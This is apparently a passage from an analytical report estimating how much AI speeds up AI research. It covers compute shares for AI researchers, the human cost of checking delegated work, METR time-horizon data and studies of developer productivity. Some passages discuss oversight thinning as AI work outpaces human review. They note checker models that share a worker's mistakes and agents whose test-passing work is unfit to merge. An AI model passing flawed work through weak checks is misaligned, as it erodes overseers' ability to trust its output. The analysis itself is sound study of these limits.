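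Greenblatt and Lifland's example gives AI researchers a fifth of the company's chips. If the other four fifths ran experiments, progress would be 6 percent below the formula's maximum. But the company also has to train models. If only half of the other chips ran experiments, researchers would have a third of the compute split between researchers and experiments, close to the share in the rule.

The AI Futures Model fixes the shares of compute by assumption instead of calculating the best division. The best division depends on what the company is trying to maximize, which is hard to decide. A company that wanted only the best possible model at the end of the year would spend all its compute on experiments until a certain date and then switch everything to training. Actual companies release models throughout the year and have to keep customers, so a fixed division may describe them better.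 But fixed shares don't change when AI researchers improve or take less compute to run, and the forecast may then have too many researchers and too few experiments, or the reverse.

### The argument for running no copies

Inference Magazine argues that a laboratory should run no AI researchers until their ideas are better than those of its best people. Researchers already have long lists of ideas and too little compute to test them. If an AI's ideas are no better than theirs, running it takes chips away from experiments with no benefit. The article says that a laboratory would not use an AI whose ideas were 90 percent as good as its best researchers', but would use one whose ideas were 5 percent better.

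The article also objects to forecasts that run millions of copies on the cluster that trained the model, since the company would have nowhere to train the next model. Its rough guess is that a laboratory spends about 60 percent of its compute on customers, 20 percent on its largest training run, 10 percent on experiments and 10 percent on other work. If the compute for AI researchers had to come out of the 10 percent for experiments, the share rule would give them less than 4 percent of the company's compute.

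This is a good argument against running AI systems just to produce more ideas. But researchers also find bugs, stop bad runs early and work out why an experiment failed, which all get more from the same compute. According to the article, AI might help by building tests for new models or by freeing people to think, but writing the code for experiments probably doesn't take up much of a researcher's time.

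The article's evidence suggests that labor still matters. It quotes Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, who guessed that ten times as much compute would make work on the company's Gemini models about five times faster. In the production function, that implies an exponent of 0.7 on experiment compute and leaves 0.3 for labor. With those exponents and a λ of 0.6, the best share of compute for AI researchers is about 20 percent.

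Laboratories also keep hiring people. By the article's figures, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs about $1.6 billion a year, or $16,000 per chip, while researchers earn from a few hundred thousand to a few million dollars. A laboratory that pays a researcher $1 million a year could instead run about 60 more chips. If hiring is the right choice, an AI that does the same work is worth running whenever it needs fewer than 60 chips. The limit could be lower, because companies may hire partly to keep talent from rivals, but at Greenblatt's rate an AI needs less than one chip to do one person's work.

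Whether to run the first copy therefore depends mostly on how much compute it needs. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and a million H100s for experiments. Moving one percent of the chips to AI researchers would slow progress by 0.5 percent, and under the production function, about 17 more researchers would make up for that. At Greenblatt's rate, those 10,000 chips would run the equivalent of 17,000 people. The laboratory would break even if each AI researcher needed a thousand times as much compute as at that rate.

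Eth and Davidson considered early AI researchers about that inefficient. A laboratory with such systems might be right to run none, or to use them only on the few questions where their ideas are better than people's. Inference Magazine accepts that cheaper AI researchers could speed up progress considerably, and that AI systems much better than people at predicting results could do so even with no more compute for experiments.

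## Errors, checking and limited human attention

An AI researcher that runs on less than one chip may still need a lot of human time. As long as people set the tasks and are responsible for the results, someone has to explain each task, check the output and fix any errors. Gross labor is the number of hours that instances work, and net labor is those hours minus the human hours their work takes up.

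### The human cost of a delegated task

Suppose a task would take a researcher 8 hours by hand. She needs 15 minutes to explain it to an AI agent and 1 hour to check the result, and if the agent has failed she does the whole task herself. If the agent succeeds with probability p, her expected time in hours is

0.25 + 1 + 8 × (1 − p)

| Success rate | Human hours per task | Work done per human hour, relative to working by hand |
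|---|---|---|
| 15.6% | 8.00 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 5.25 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 2.85 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 1.65 | 4.8 |
| 100% | 1.25 | 6.4 |

If the agent succeeds less than about 16 percent of the time, she would save time by not using it. Even a perfect agent can't multiply her output by more than 6.4, because she still has to explain the task and check the work. More chips or faster agents don't change that limit.

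In this example the check catches every failure. If it catches only three in four, then at 80 percent success she redoes 15 percent of the tasks and accepts a faulty result in 5 percent. Her time falls to 2.45 hours per task, so delegation looks better. But suppose each missed error later wastes 20 hours because colleagues build on the result before anyone notices. The total time is then 3.45 hours per task, and the gain is 2.3 times. If a missed error wastes 100 hours, the gain almost disappears. People also make mistakes when they do the work themselves, so a fair comparison counts only the agent's errors beyond the human rate.

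With the same numbers, an hour of checking is worthwhile only if a missed error wastes more than about 15 hours. At a 95 percent success rate, the threshold rises to about 35 hours. People therefore have good reason to check less as agents become more reliable. If they do, a larger share of the remaining errors will go undetected.

### Time horizons at different levels of reliability

METR estimates an agent's time horizon from its success rate on tasks of different lengths. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran most models about eight times on each task, timed people on the same tasks, and fitted a logistic curve relating success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The usual horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate, but the curve also gives a shorter horizon for 80 percent success.

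METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 16 hours or more. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80 percent horizon as 4 hours. If the 50 percent horizon were exactly 16 hours, the curve would predict a success rate of 16/(16 + t) on a task that takes a person t hours. The table applies these predicted rates to the delegation example, assuming that each task takes 15 minutes to explain and an eighth of its length to check.

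| Task length in human hours | Predicted success rate | Work done per human hour, relative to working by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 89% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 67% | 2.0 |
| 16 | 50% | 1.6 |
| 40 | 29% | 1.2 |

Such an agent saves the largest share of human time on tasks of about two hours, far below its 50 percent horizon. Shorter tasks are hardly worth explaining to the agent, and on longer ones the researcher too often has to start again.

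Reliability matters more in a long project because later steps build on earlier ones. If an error in any of ten steps ruins the project, it succeeds 11 percent of the time when each step is 80 percent reliable, 60 percent of the time at 95 percent reliability, and 90 percent of the time at 99 percent. On the curve above, the agent reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about ten minutes. Checking each step stops errors from spreading, but the researcher then has to make ten checks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the single steps.

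But failures are probably not independent. The curve gives a 29 percent success rate for a 40-hour task, well above the 11 percent expected from ten 4-hour steps with independent failures. Agents may repair some of their own mistakes, or they may fail mostly on certain kinds of task, regardless of length. The difference could also come from extending the curve too far, since nobody had measured this model reliably at 40 hours.

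In May 2026 METR warned that time horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Its estimate of the 50 percent horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human times for those are more often guesses. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes another METR researcher, David Rein, calling the measurement "extremely noisy". If the curve has the same shape as before, delegating an 8-hour task multiplies a researcher's output by 1.3 with a 5.3-hour horizon and by 3.8 with a 66-hour horizon.

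METR's tasks also differ from research in ways that favor the agents. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own statement that a computer can score every task and that very few tasks carry a penalty for mistakes. A time horizon therefore leaves out most of the later harm from a missed error.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. The resulting report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

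### How often people step in

AI companies have begun to publish success rates on their own researchers' tasks. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks that staff gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group involved at least one human intervention. The analysis excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes. It counts interventions but doesn't measure their length, so one could be a single sentence or an hour of debugging.

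The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the rate at which agents succeed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. In the 8-hour example, a researcher using an agent that succeeds 13 percent of the time would have needed 8.2 hours, slightly more than by hand. With a 35 percent success rate, she needs 6.45 hours, which is about 1.2 times as fast as by hand.

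The researcher can improve on that by stepping in, because a failed attempt is often partly usable. If an hour of her help rescues half of the failures, her expected time falls to 4.5 hours and the gain rises to 1.8 times. She can also choose which tasks to delegate. Agents succeeded on their own 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs, 35 percent when launching them, and 25 percent when writing code to run finished models.

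Naam uses the companies' data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research. He estimates an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that METR's trend would predict horizons 33 and 41 times as long for current models. Fitting a METR-style curve to OpenAI's two October figures gives a similar 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes, and a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours.

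Part of the discrepancy arises because the organizations use different human baselines. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The company figures rest on a rough classification, but they are more useful for estimating net labor because the person whose time the agent saves is usually an expert in the work.

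### The limit on attention

If each instance needs some human attention every day, the number of useful instances is at most

people × minutes each can give per day ÷ minutes each instance needs per day

A laboratory with 1,000 researchers who each supervise AI instances for 6 hours a day has 360,000 minutes of supervision available daily. If each instance needs 20 minutes a day, the laboratory can use 18,000 instances, even if its chips could run more. Doubling the instances' speed doesn't increase the total work, because each instance then needs twice as many decisions and checks a day, so the laboratory can supervise only 9,000. Human attention in effect limits the total thinking, N × s, where N is the number of instances and s is their speed.

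Greenblatt and Lifland's automated company runs 200,000 AI researchers, each doing the work of 50 people. If it kept the 4,000 employees of the ordinary company and they all supervised for 6 hours a day, each AI would get about 7 minutes of supervision a day, or less than 9 seconds for each day of human-equivalent work. A forecast with numbers like these implies that people no longer check almost any of the work.

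Real laboratories are far from that point. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization ran agents for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days per human workday. If its staff had done nothing else, they could have given each agent day about 2.6 hours of attention. But OpenAI also reports that a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once. Those researchers run short of attention first.

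In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe an employee of a leading company who used AI to generate about a thousand new training environments. At an hour each, he would have needed half a year to check them. Toner and colleagues expect automation to leave people less time for review and to produce fewer results that people can readily understand. They note that researchers already have trouble fully understanding AI output.

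Waiting for human attention reduces an AI agent's effective speedup, as waiting for experiments does. An agent that thinks 30 times faster than a person finishes an 8-hour task in 16 minutes. If it also has to wait an hour for someone to answer a question, the task takes 76 minutes and the speedup falls to 6.3 times.

*AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) models how limited attention affects team size. A leader divides one unit of attention among projects, and team members or AI systems carry out the work, which Fourie calls execution. The laboratory's output is proportional to execution raised to a power β, which is below 1 because attention doesn't grow with execution. At β = 0.6, doubling execution raises output by 52 percent. Better AI makes execution cheaper, so the leader uses more of it, but AI also takes over tasks from team members. The table shows the benchmark case, in which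 AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs and can eventually do every task. All figures are relative to a laboratory without AI.

| Share of tasks automated | Execution | Human team members | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 24 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| 93% | 88 | 6.5 | 15 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 | 28 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 | 32 |

The team grows until AI does about 93 percent of the tasks, then shrinks until only the leader is left. If more than 7.4 percent of the tasks always needed a person, the team would never shrink. So a company could automate most of its research and still hire more researchers, which makes rising headcounts weak evidence that AI contributes little.

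In Fourie's model, a leader can spread attention as thinly as necessary. In the delegation example, each task needs at least 1.25 hours, so output can rise to at most 6.4 times its original level. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether a leader can supervise a hundred projects by giving each one less attention, and no data settle this. Fourie followed 2,279 principal investigators and 36,186 preprints through 2025 and found no detectable effect of AI on the number of authors. He had expected none because research use of coding agents took off only at the end of that year.

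Fourie also forecasts that teams in fields such as algebra will be largest around 2028, if those fields eventually adopt AI fully. That date may be too early, because he estimates the automated share of tasks from METR's 50 percent horizon, and a researcher who delegates at that level of reliability still spends most of her time redoing failures.

### Automatic checking

A laboratory can raise the limit set by human attention by letting software or other AI systems do most of the checking. Suppose an AI checker catches three in four failures and sends them back to the agent, which tries again until the checker passes the work. The researcher spends 15 minutes explaining each 8-hour task and an hour checking one result in ten, so she needs 0.35 hours per task, a 23-fold gain. But if the agent succeeds on 80 percent of attempts, about 6 percent of the accepted results are faulty (ignoring those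 her spot checks catch). If each faulty result takes up 20 hours of her time later, the average rises to about 1.5 hours per task and the gain falls to 5.2-fold.

A second AI checker helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. If the two checkers' mistakes are independent, 1.5 percent of accepted results are faulty and the gain rises to about 12 times. If the second misses exactly what the first misses, as another copy of the same model might, the gain stays at 5.2 times. The worst case is a checker that shares the worker's mistakes, because if one instance misreads an instruction and produces the wrong thing, another that misreads it the same way will approve the result.

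Tests written in advance avoid that problem but cover only what their writers thought of. METR (2026) measured how much the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, leave out. Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter an open-source project, reviewed 296 code changes proposed by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that their projects had already adopted. They did not know who had written each change. They accepted only 68 percent of the human changes, so METR scaled the AI results accordingly. After that adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the models' pass rate on the tests, and roughly half of the changes that passed were not good enough to merge. Some were poorly written, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

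A laboratory whose agents pass the tests on 80 percent of tasks might expect the 2.8-fold gain in the first example. If reviewers would reject half of that work, the true success rate is 40 percent and the gain is 1.3-fold. This calculation overstates the loss, because many rejected changes need repair rather than a fresh start, and METR gave the agents no chance to respond to feedback. The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

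Newer models still have trouble with hard cases. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports on FrontierCode, a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers listed their requirements for accepting a change. The best model on its hardest tasks in June, Claude Opus 4.8, met these requirements 13.4 percent of the time. Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI says that tests taken from real projects often accept only one particular solution, though METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected change for only one of the 27 problems they examined.

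Acceptance rates look much higher in everyday use. Projects merged 71.5 percent of 33,596 GitHub pull requests by five coding agents, according to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026). *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) puts the rate at 84 percent for documentation, 64 percent for bug fixes and 55 percent for performance improvements.

But a merge doesn't prove that anybody checked the fix. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 1,105 performance fixes by agents, 57 percent of which were merged. For three of the agents, the person who ran the agent also merged the fix in 81 to 95 percent of the merged cases, usually within minutes and without leaving a review. When the researchers reran rejected fixes, most of the claimed improvements failed. The accepted fixes may have been better, but reviewers can't know that without measuring the improvement.

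Measuring improvements takes compute as well as human attention. METR had six models try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, and The Decoder reports that careful verification showed the apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent.

Open-ended research has no test to pass, so an automatic checker has to use judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate funds for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help, including hundreds of experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers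 then graded the agents' results as conference reviewers would. They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

The agents could ask for AI reviews as they worked. One reviewer, another AI agent that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in any round of revision. Its criticisms largely matched those the human experts made later, so it didn't simply share the mistakes of the agents writing the papers. But it listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. They also gave too much weight to favorable reviews of their early drafts from an outside AI tool. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell how good the AI reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done as well.

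METR's November tests also suggest that AI judgment is weak. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had their own ways of answering the questions. The runs are still useful evidence of where human attention would help most. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach in the remaining five and a half days. A researcher who spent an hour with each agent when it gave up those goals might have improved the result far more than by spending that hour checking the finished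 paper. If so, the amount of attention an instance needs depends a good deal on the timing, and a laboratory could supervise more instances by reviewing their early decisions.

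## What studies of AI-assisted engineers and researchers measure

In the delegation examples, AI multiplies a researcher's output by anything from 1 to 6.4, depending on how often the agent succeeds. Several groups have tried to measure the gain directly by studying people who use AI at work. They measure time per task, amount of code written, products finished, or how much faster the workers believe they are. These measures can differ widely. With an AI agent, an engineer might fix a given bug in half the time, write five times as much code, release the same number of products and feel three times as fast. The labor multiplier is effective research labor with AI divided by effective research labor without it, which is different from all of these measures.

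### Time per task

Early trials gave all participants the same exercise. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as people typed, finished 56 percent faster. But the exercise was very basic, and Copilot's training data probably included many similar programs.

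METR tested real work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on large open-source projects, where they had worked for five years on average. The tasks took about two hours each. METR allowed or prohibited AI for each task at random, with equal probability. The developers described their tasks before this assignment, so they couldn't make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces afterwards. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

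Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had shortened them by 20 percent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39 and 38 percent, respectively.

The slowdown is now only of historical interest, since it concerns old models and developers who knew their projects unusually well. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed still matters to anyone who relies on surveys. They thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast (1/0.8), when they were working at 0.84 times their normal speed (1/1.19).

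In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new developers took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). These estimates imply that the two groups worked 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast with AI as without it.

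METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

Suppose a developer has ten four-hour tasks. AI doesn't help with seven of them but cuts the other three to an hour each. All ten then take 31 hours instead of 40, so she works 1.29 times as fast. If she keeps those three out of the trial because she would hate to do them by hand, the trial measures no speedup. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but it can't tell from the data by how much.

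Running several agents at once also makes time hard to measure, because people work on something else while an agent runs. In another study, METR (2026) examined 5,305 session records from seven of its staff who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work that succeeded, and METR compared this with the time the staff member was active. The ratio of estimated time to active time ranged from about 1.5 to 13 and was highest for the person who ran the most agents at once.

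METR treats these ratios as soft upper limits on the true gain because the judge usually estimated longer times than people did, and the records leave out everything staff did without the agent. If a researcher works four times as fast with the agent for half of her day and spends the other half in meetings, where it saves no time, her overall gain by this measure is 2.5-fold.

### Amount of code

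AI companies often report the share of their own code that AI writes. Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code, which engineers then approve, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026). In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive said AI wrote 20 to 30 percent of the code for some projects. Anthropic claims that Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, according to The Next Web.

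Outside researchers find lower shares in public code. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognize AI-written functions and applied it to work by 170,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of American developers' new functions in Python, the main language of AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds traces of AI in 17 percent of pull requests (proposed code changes) in public AI research projects. The true share is probably higher, because not all AI use leaves a trace.

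A high share of AI-written code doesn't imply a large gain in labor. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where the share of pull requests labeled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent. If people had kept writing as many pull requests as before and AI had supplied the rest, output would have risen tenfold. Pull requests per active developer only about doubled, so the number people wrote without AI fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. Roughly 40 percent of the AI-written pull requests therefore replaced ones that people would previously have written themselves.

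Counts of completed work are more informative, especially when a company decides at random who gets the tool. The largest such study, by Cui and colleagues, covers three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Developers with Copilot completed 26 percent more tasks on average. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), most of the gain went to junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that weekly pull requests rose 13 to 22 percent at Microsoft and 8 to 9 percent at Accenture. Other randomized trials in companies found no significant change in merged pull requests. All of this evidence predates today's agents.

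The company evidence on agents is observational. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026, when the company introduced Claude Code and a similar agent from GitHub. Engineers who adopted the agents merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they otherwise would have. They already had older versions of Copilot, so their total gain over working without AI may be larger.

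The company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI, without limiting what they could spend on it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain at the level of use in April 2026.

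The developers don't seem to have reached the target just by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14 and 18 percent, the second not statistically significant. He and colleagues think the stricter methods understate an effect that grows with experience, but they also consider their own estimates an upper bound on the gain at a typical company. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and a count of pull requests doesn't include that extra work.

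### Finished products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code written with AI tools reaches users. They combined public records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because developers from the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of code suggestions, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

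| Measure | Output with AI, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still have to review changes, combine them and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it, so more code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers. In the four app marketplaces they examined, the number of new apps had risen, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

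The figure of 2.8 for commits probably overstates the gain in total work. It averages each developer's percentage change, so developers who did little before count as much as those who did a lot. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent, but total commits rise by only 11 percent. With agents that work alongside them, the least active quarter of developers gained 217 percent and the most active quarter 62 percent. But the figure for releases could be too low, because a release can contain more improvements than it used to.

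### What people report

Surveys can cover work that doesn't show up in code. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers how much AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about value were only 1.4 to 2 times. For one of those questions, respondents estimated how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, which is close to a measure of effective research labor.

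METR expected higher answers to the question about copies than to a question about how long the same work would have taken without AI, because copies working in parallel lose some efficiency. With a parallelization exponent of 0.6, one person working twice as fast is worth 3.2 copies working at normal speed. The answers about copies were not clearly higher, so the respondents probably did not think about these losses.

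Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. METR examined seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents made the same error, a reported gain of 2 times would be a true gain of about 1.3 times, but nobody knows whether people still misjudge AI by that much.

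Anthropic has surveyed its own staff about their productivity. METR notes that the surveys published with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, and that a poll published with Claude Mythos had 130. The respondents are assessing their own productivity and have an interest in the product. METR also suspects that they consider how long their current tasks would have taken without AI, which exaggerates the gain if they would not have done some of those tasks without it.

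### From time savings to a labor multiplier

Suppose a researcher spends 3 hours of a 10-hour day on work that AI makes three times as fast. That work now takes 1 hour and the rest still takes 7, so she finishes the day's work in 8 hours. Her labor multiplier is 10/8, or 1.25. If AI did that work instantly, the multiplier would be only 1.43.

The 30 percent has to be her share of time before she had AI. If she now spends 3 hours a day on AI-assisted work that would have taken 9 hours without AI, her present day would have taken 16 hours, which gives a multiplier of 1.6. METR (2026) calls the figure based on her time before AI uplift on old tasks, and the figure based on her present time uplift on new tasks. The gain in the value of her work normally lies between the two. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show this in *Formal Uplift* with a model of a worker who divides a fixed amount of time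 among tasks to maximize value. If the researcher's two kinds of work combine in Cobb-Douglas form, she still spends 30 percent of her time on the AI-assisted kind, and the value of her work rises 1.39-fold (3^0.3).

The three figures differ more when AI saves more time. In one of METR's examples, an engineer splits her time equally between documents and pull requests, and AI makes the pull requests five times as fast. Her gain is 1.67-fold on her old tasks, 3-fold on her new tasks and 2.24-fold in value.

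METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy, such as building an attractive display for data that a plain table would have shown well enough. In a survey, Anthropic staff reported that they would not otherwise have done 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work. For one METR staff member, such work took up 47 percent of the estimated time in a sample of eight pull requests. If the researcher in the first example spends her two saved hours on work worth half as much as usual, her multiplier falls from 1.25 to about 1.13. Half an hour of checking the AI's output would lower the original 1.25 to 1.18.

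Cunningham and Whitfill's ordering also assumes that people know how much time AI saves them. The developers in the 2025 trial did not know this. People who use AI on work it slows down can lose value even if they choose their tasks freely.

The time share and the speedup have to describe the same work. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that Claude raises economy-wide productivity by about 17 percent. They found that people regularly used it for tasks accounting for 11 percent of wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80 percent. METR considers the 17 percent figure an overestimate, because people bring Claude the jobs it does best. Translation, for example, includes both simple paragraphs, where a translator may save 80 percent of the time, and difficult contracts, where they may save none.

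A forecaster then has to convert a gain for software engineers into a gain for a whole AI laboratory. Suppose engineering and other research work each account for half of the laboratory's labor, and AI doubles the engineers' output. If the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is 0.25, the laboratory's effective labor rises by 21 percent when everyone stays in the same job, and by 35 percent when some engineers can move to the other work. Demirer and colleagues estimated that elasticity for software, and it may differ for research.

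Other differences between engineers and AI researchers could make researchers' gains from AI smaller or larger. AI laboratories employ experienced people, who gained less in several of the studies. But much research code is new and short-lived, and AI seems to help more with new code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in projects started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones. Laboratory staff can also use new models before anyone else, while every published study describes models that are already out of date.

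### Research tasks that the studies leave out

Most of the studies measure coding output, but much of AI research isn't coding. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a detailed list of AI research tasks, modeled on O*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. O*NET is too vague for this purpose. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software".

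Epoch AI lists more than 60 tasks in six categories. One category, running things, includes watching a training run for problems and fixing them, keeping a large cluster of chips working, and keeping a released model available to its users. People who do this work well may prevent the loss of weeks of computing time without opening a pull request. A researcher who decides which experiment to run next, or whether to test a training method on a larger model after it worked on a small one, may do the same.

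Epoch AI rates how automated each task currently is on a scale from 0 (AI isn't used) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At level 2, AI speeds up parts of a task that a person still mostly directs. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. This is close to what Anthropic meant when it rated Claude as leading 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development.

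Such ratings can't replace measurements of how many hours people spend on each task, and Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective. If the 26 percent refers to working time, and those tasks no longer took any human time, that alone would raise labor by a factor of 1.35. People still supervise the tasks, which would lower that factor, and AI also helps with other tasks, which would raise it.

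The studies' focus on code doesn't necessarily make their estimates too high, because AI may also save a good deal of time on work they don't count. OpenAI's agents, for example, usually succeed at monitoring training runs. AI probably saves less time on choosing experiments, since current models do poorly in tests of research judgment.

### Values for present AI assistance

The table puts the main results on a common scale, where 1 means no change.

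| Study | Period | Measure | With AI, relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Early 2025 | Speed on chosen tasks | 0.84 |
| METR's second trial | From August 2025 | Speed on chosen tasks | 1.04 to 1.22, probably too low |
| Demirer and colleagues | 2022 to 2025 | Releases | 1.3 |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Early 2026 | Merged pull requests | 1.24, on top of older AI tools |
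| He and colleagues | To April 2026 | Pull requests written | 1.46 |
| METR's survey | Early 2026 | Value of work, self-reported | 1.4 to 2 |

For a leading laboratory in early 2026, a labor multiplier of 1.2 to 1.5 is a reasonable starting point, with 2 as a high case. A multiplier of 1.2 fits a laboratory where half of the work resembles ordinary software engineering and gains 1.46-fold, while AI doesn't help with the rest (1/(0.5 + 0.5/1.46) = 1.19). A multiplier of 1.5 assumes that all research gains about as much as engineering did at the company He and colleagues studied. A model of late 2026 should probably use higher values, because agents have been improving quickly. Respondents to METR's survey thought their gain had risen from 1.3 in March 2025 to 2 a year later, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. The share of code that AI writes should not be used as a labor multiplier.

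We can infer little about full automation from these values, because very different situations can produce the same multiplier today. In each row of the next table, AI currently raises labor by a factor of 1.25. The last column shows the effect of AI becoming 30 times as fast as a person at the same tasks.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Present speedup on that work | Multiplier now | Multiplier at a 30-fold speedup |
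|---|---|---|---|
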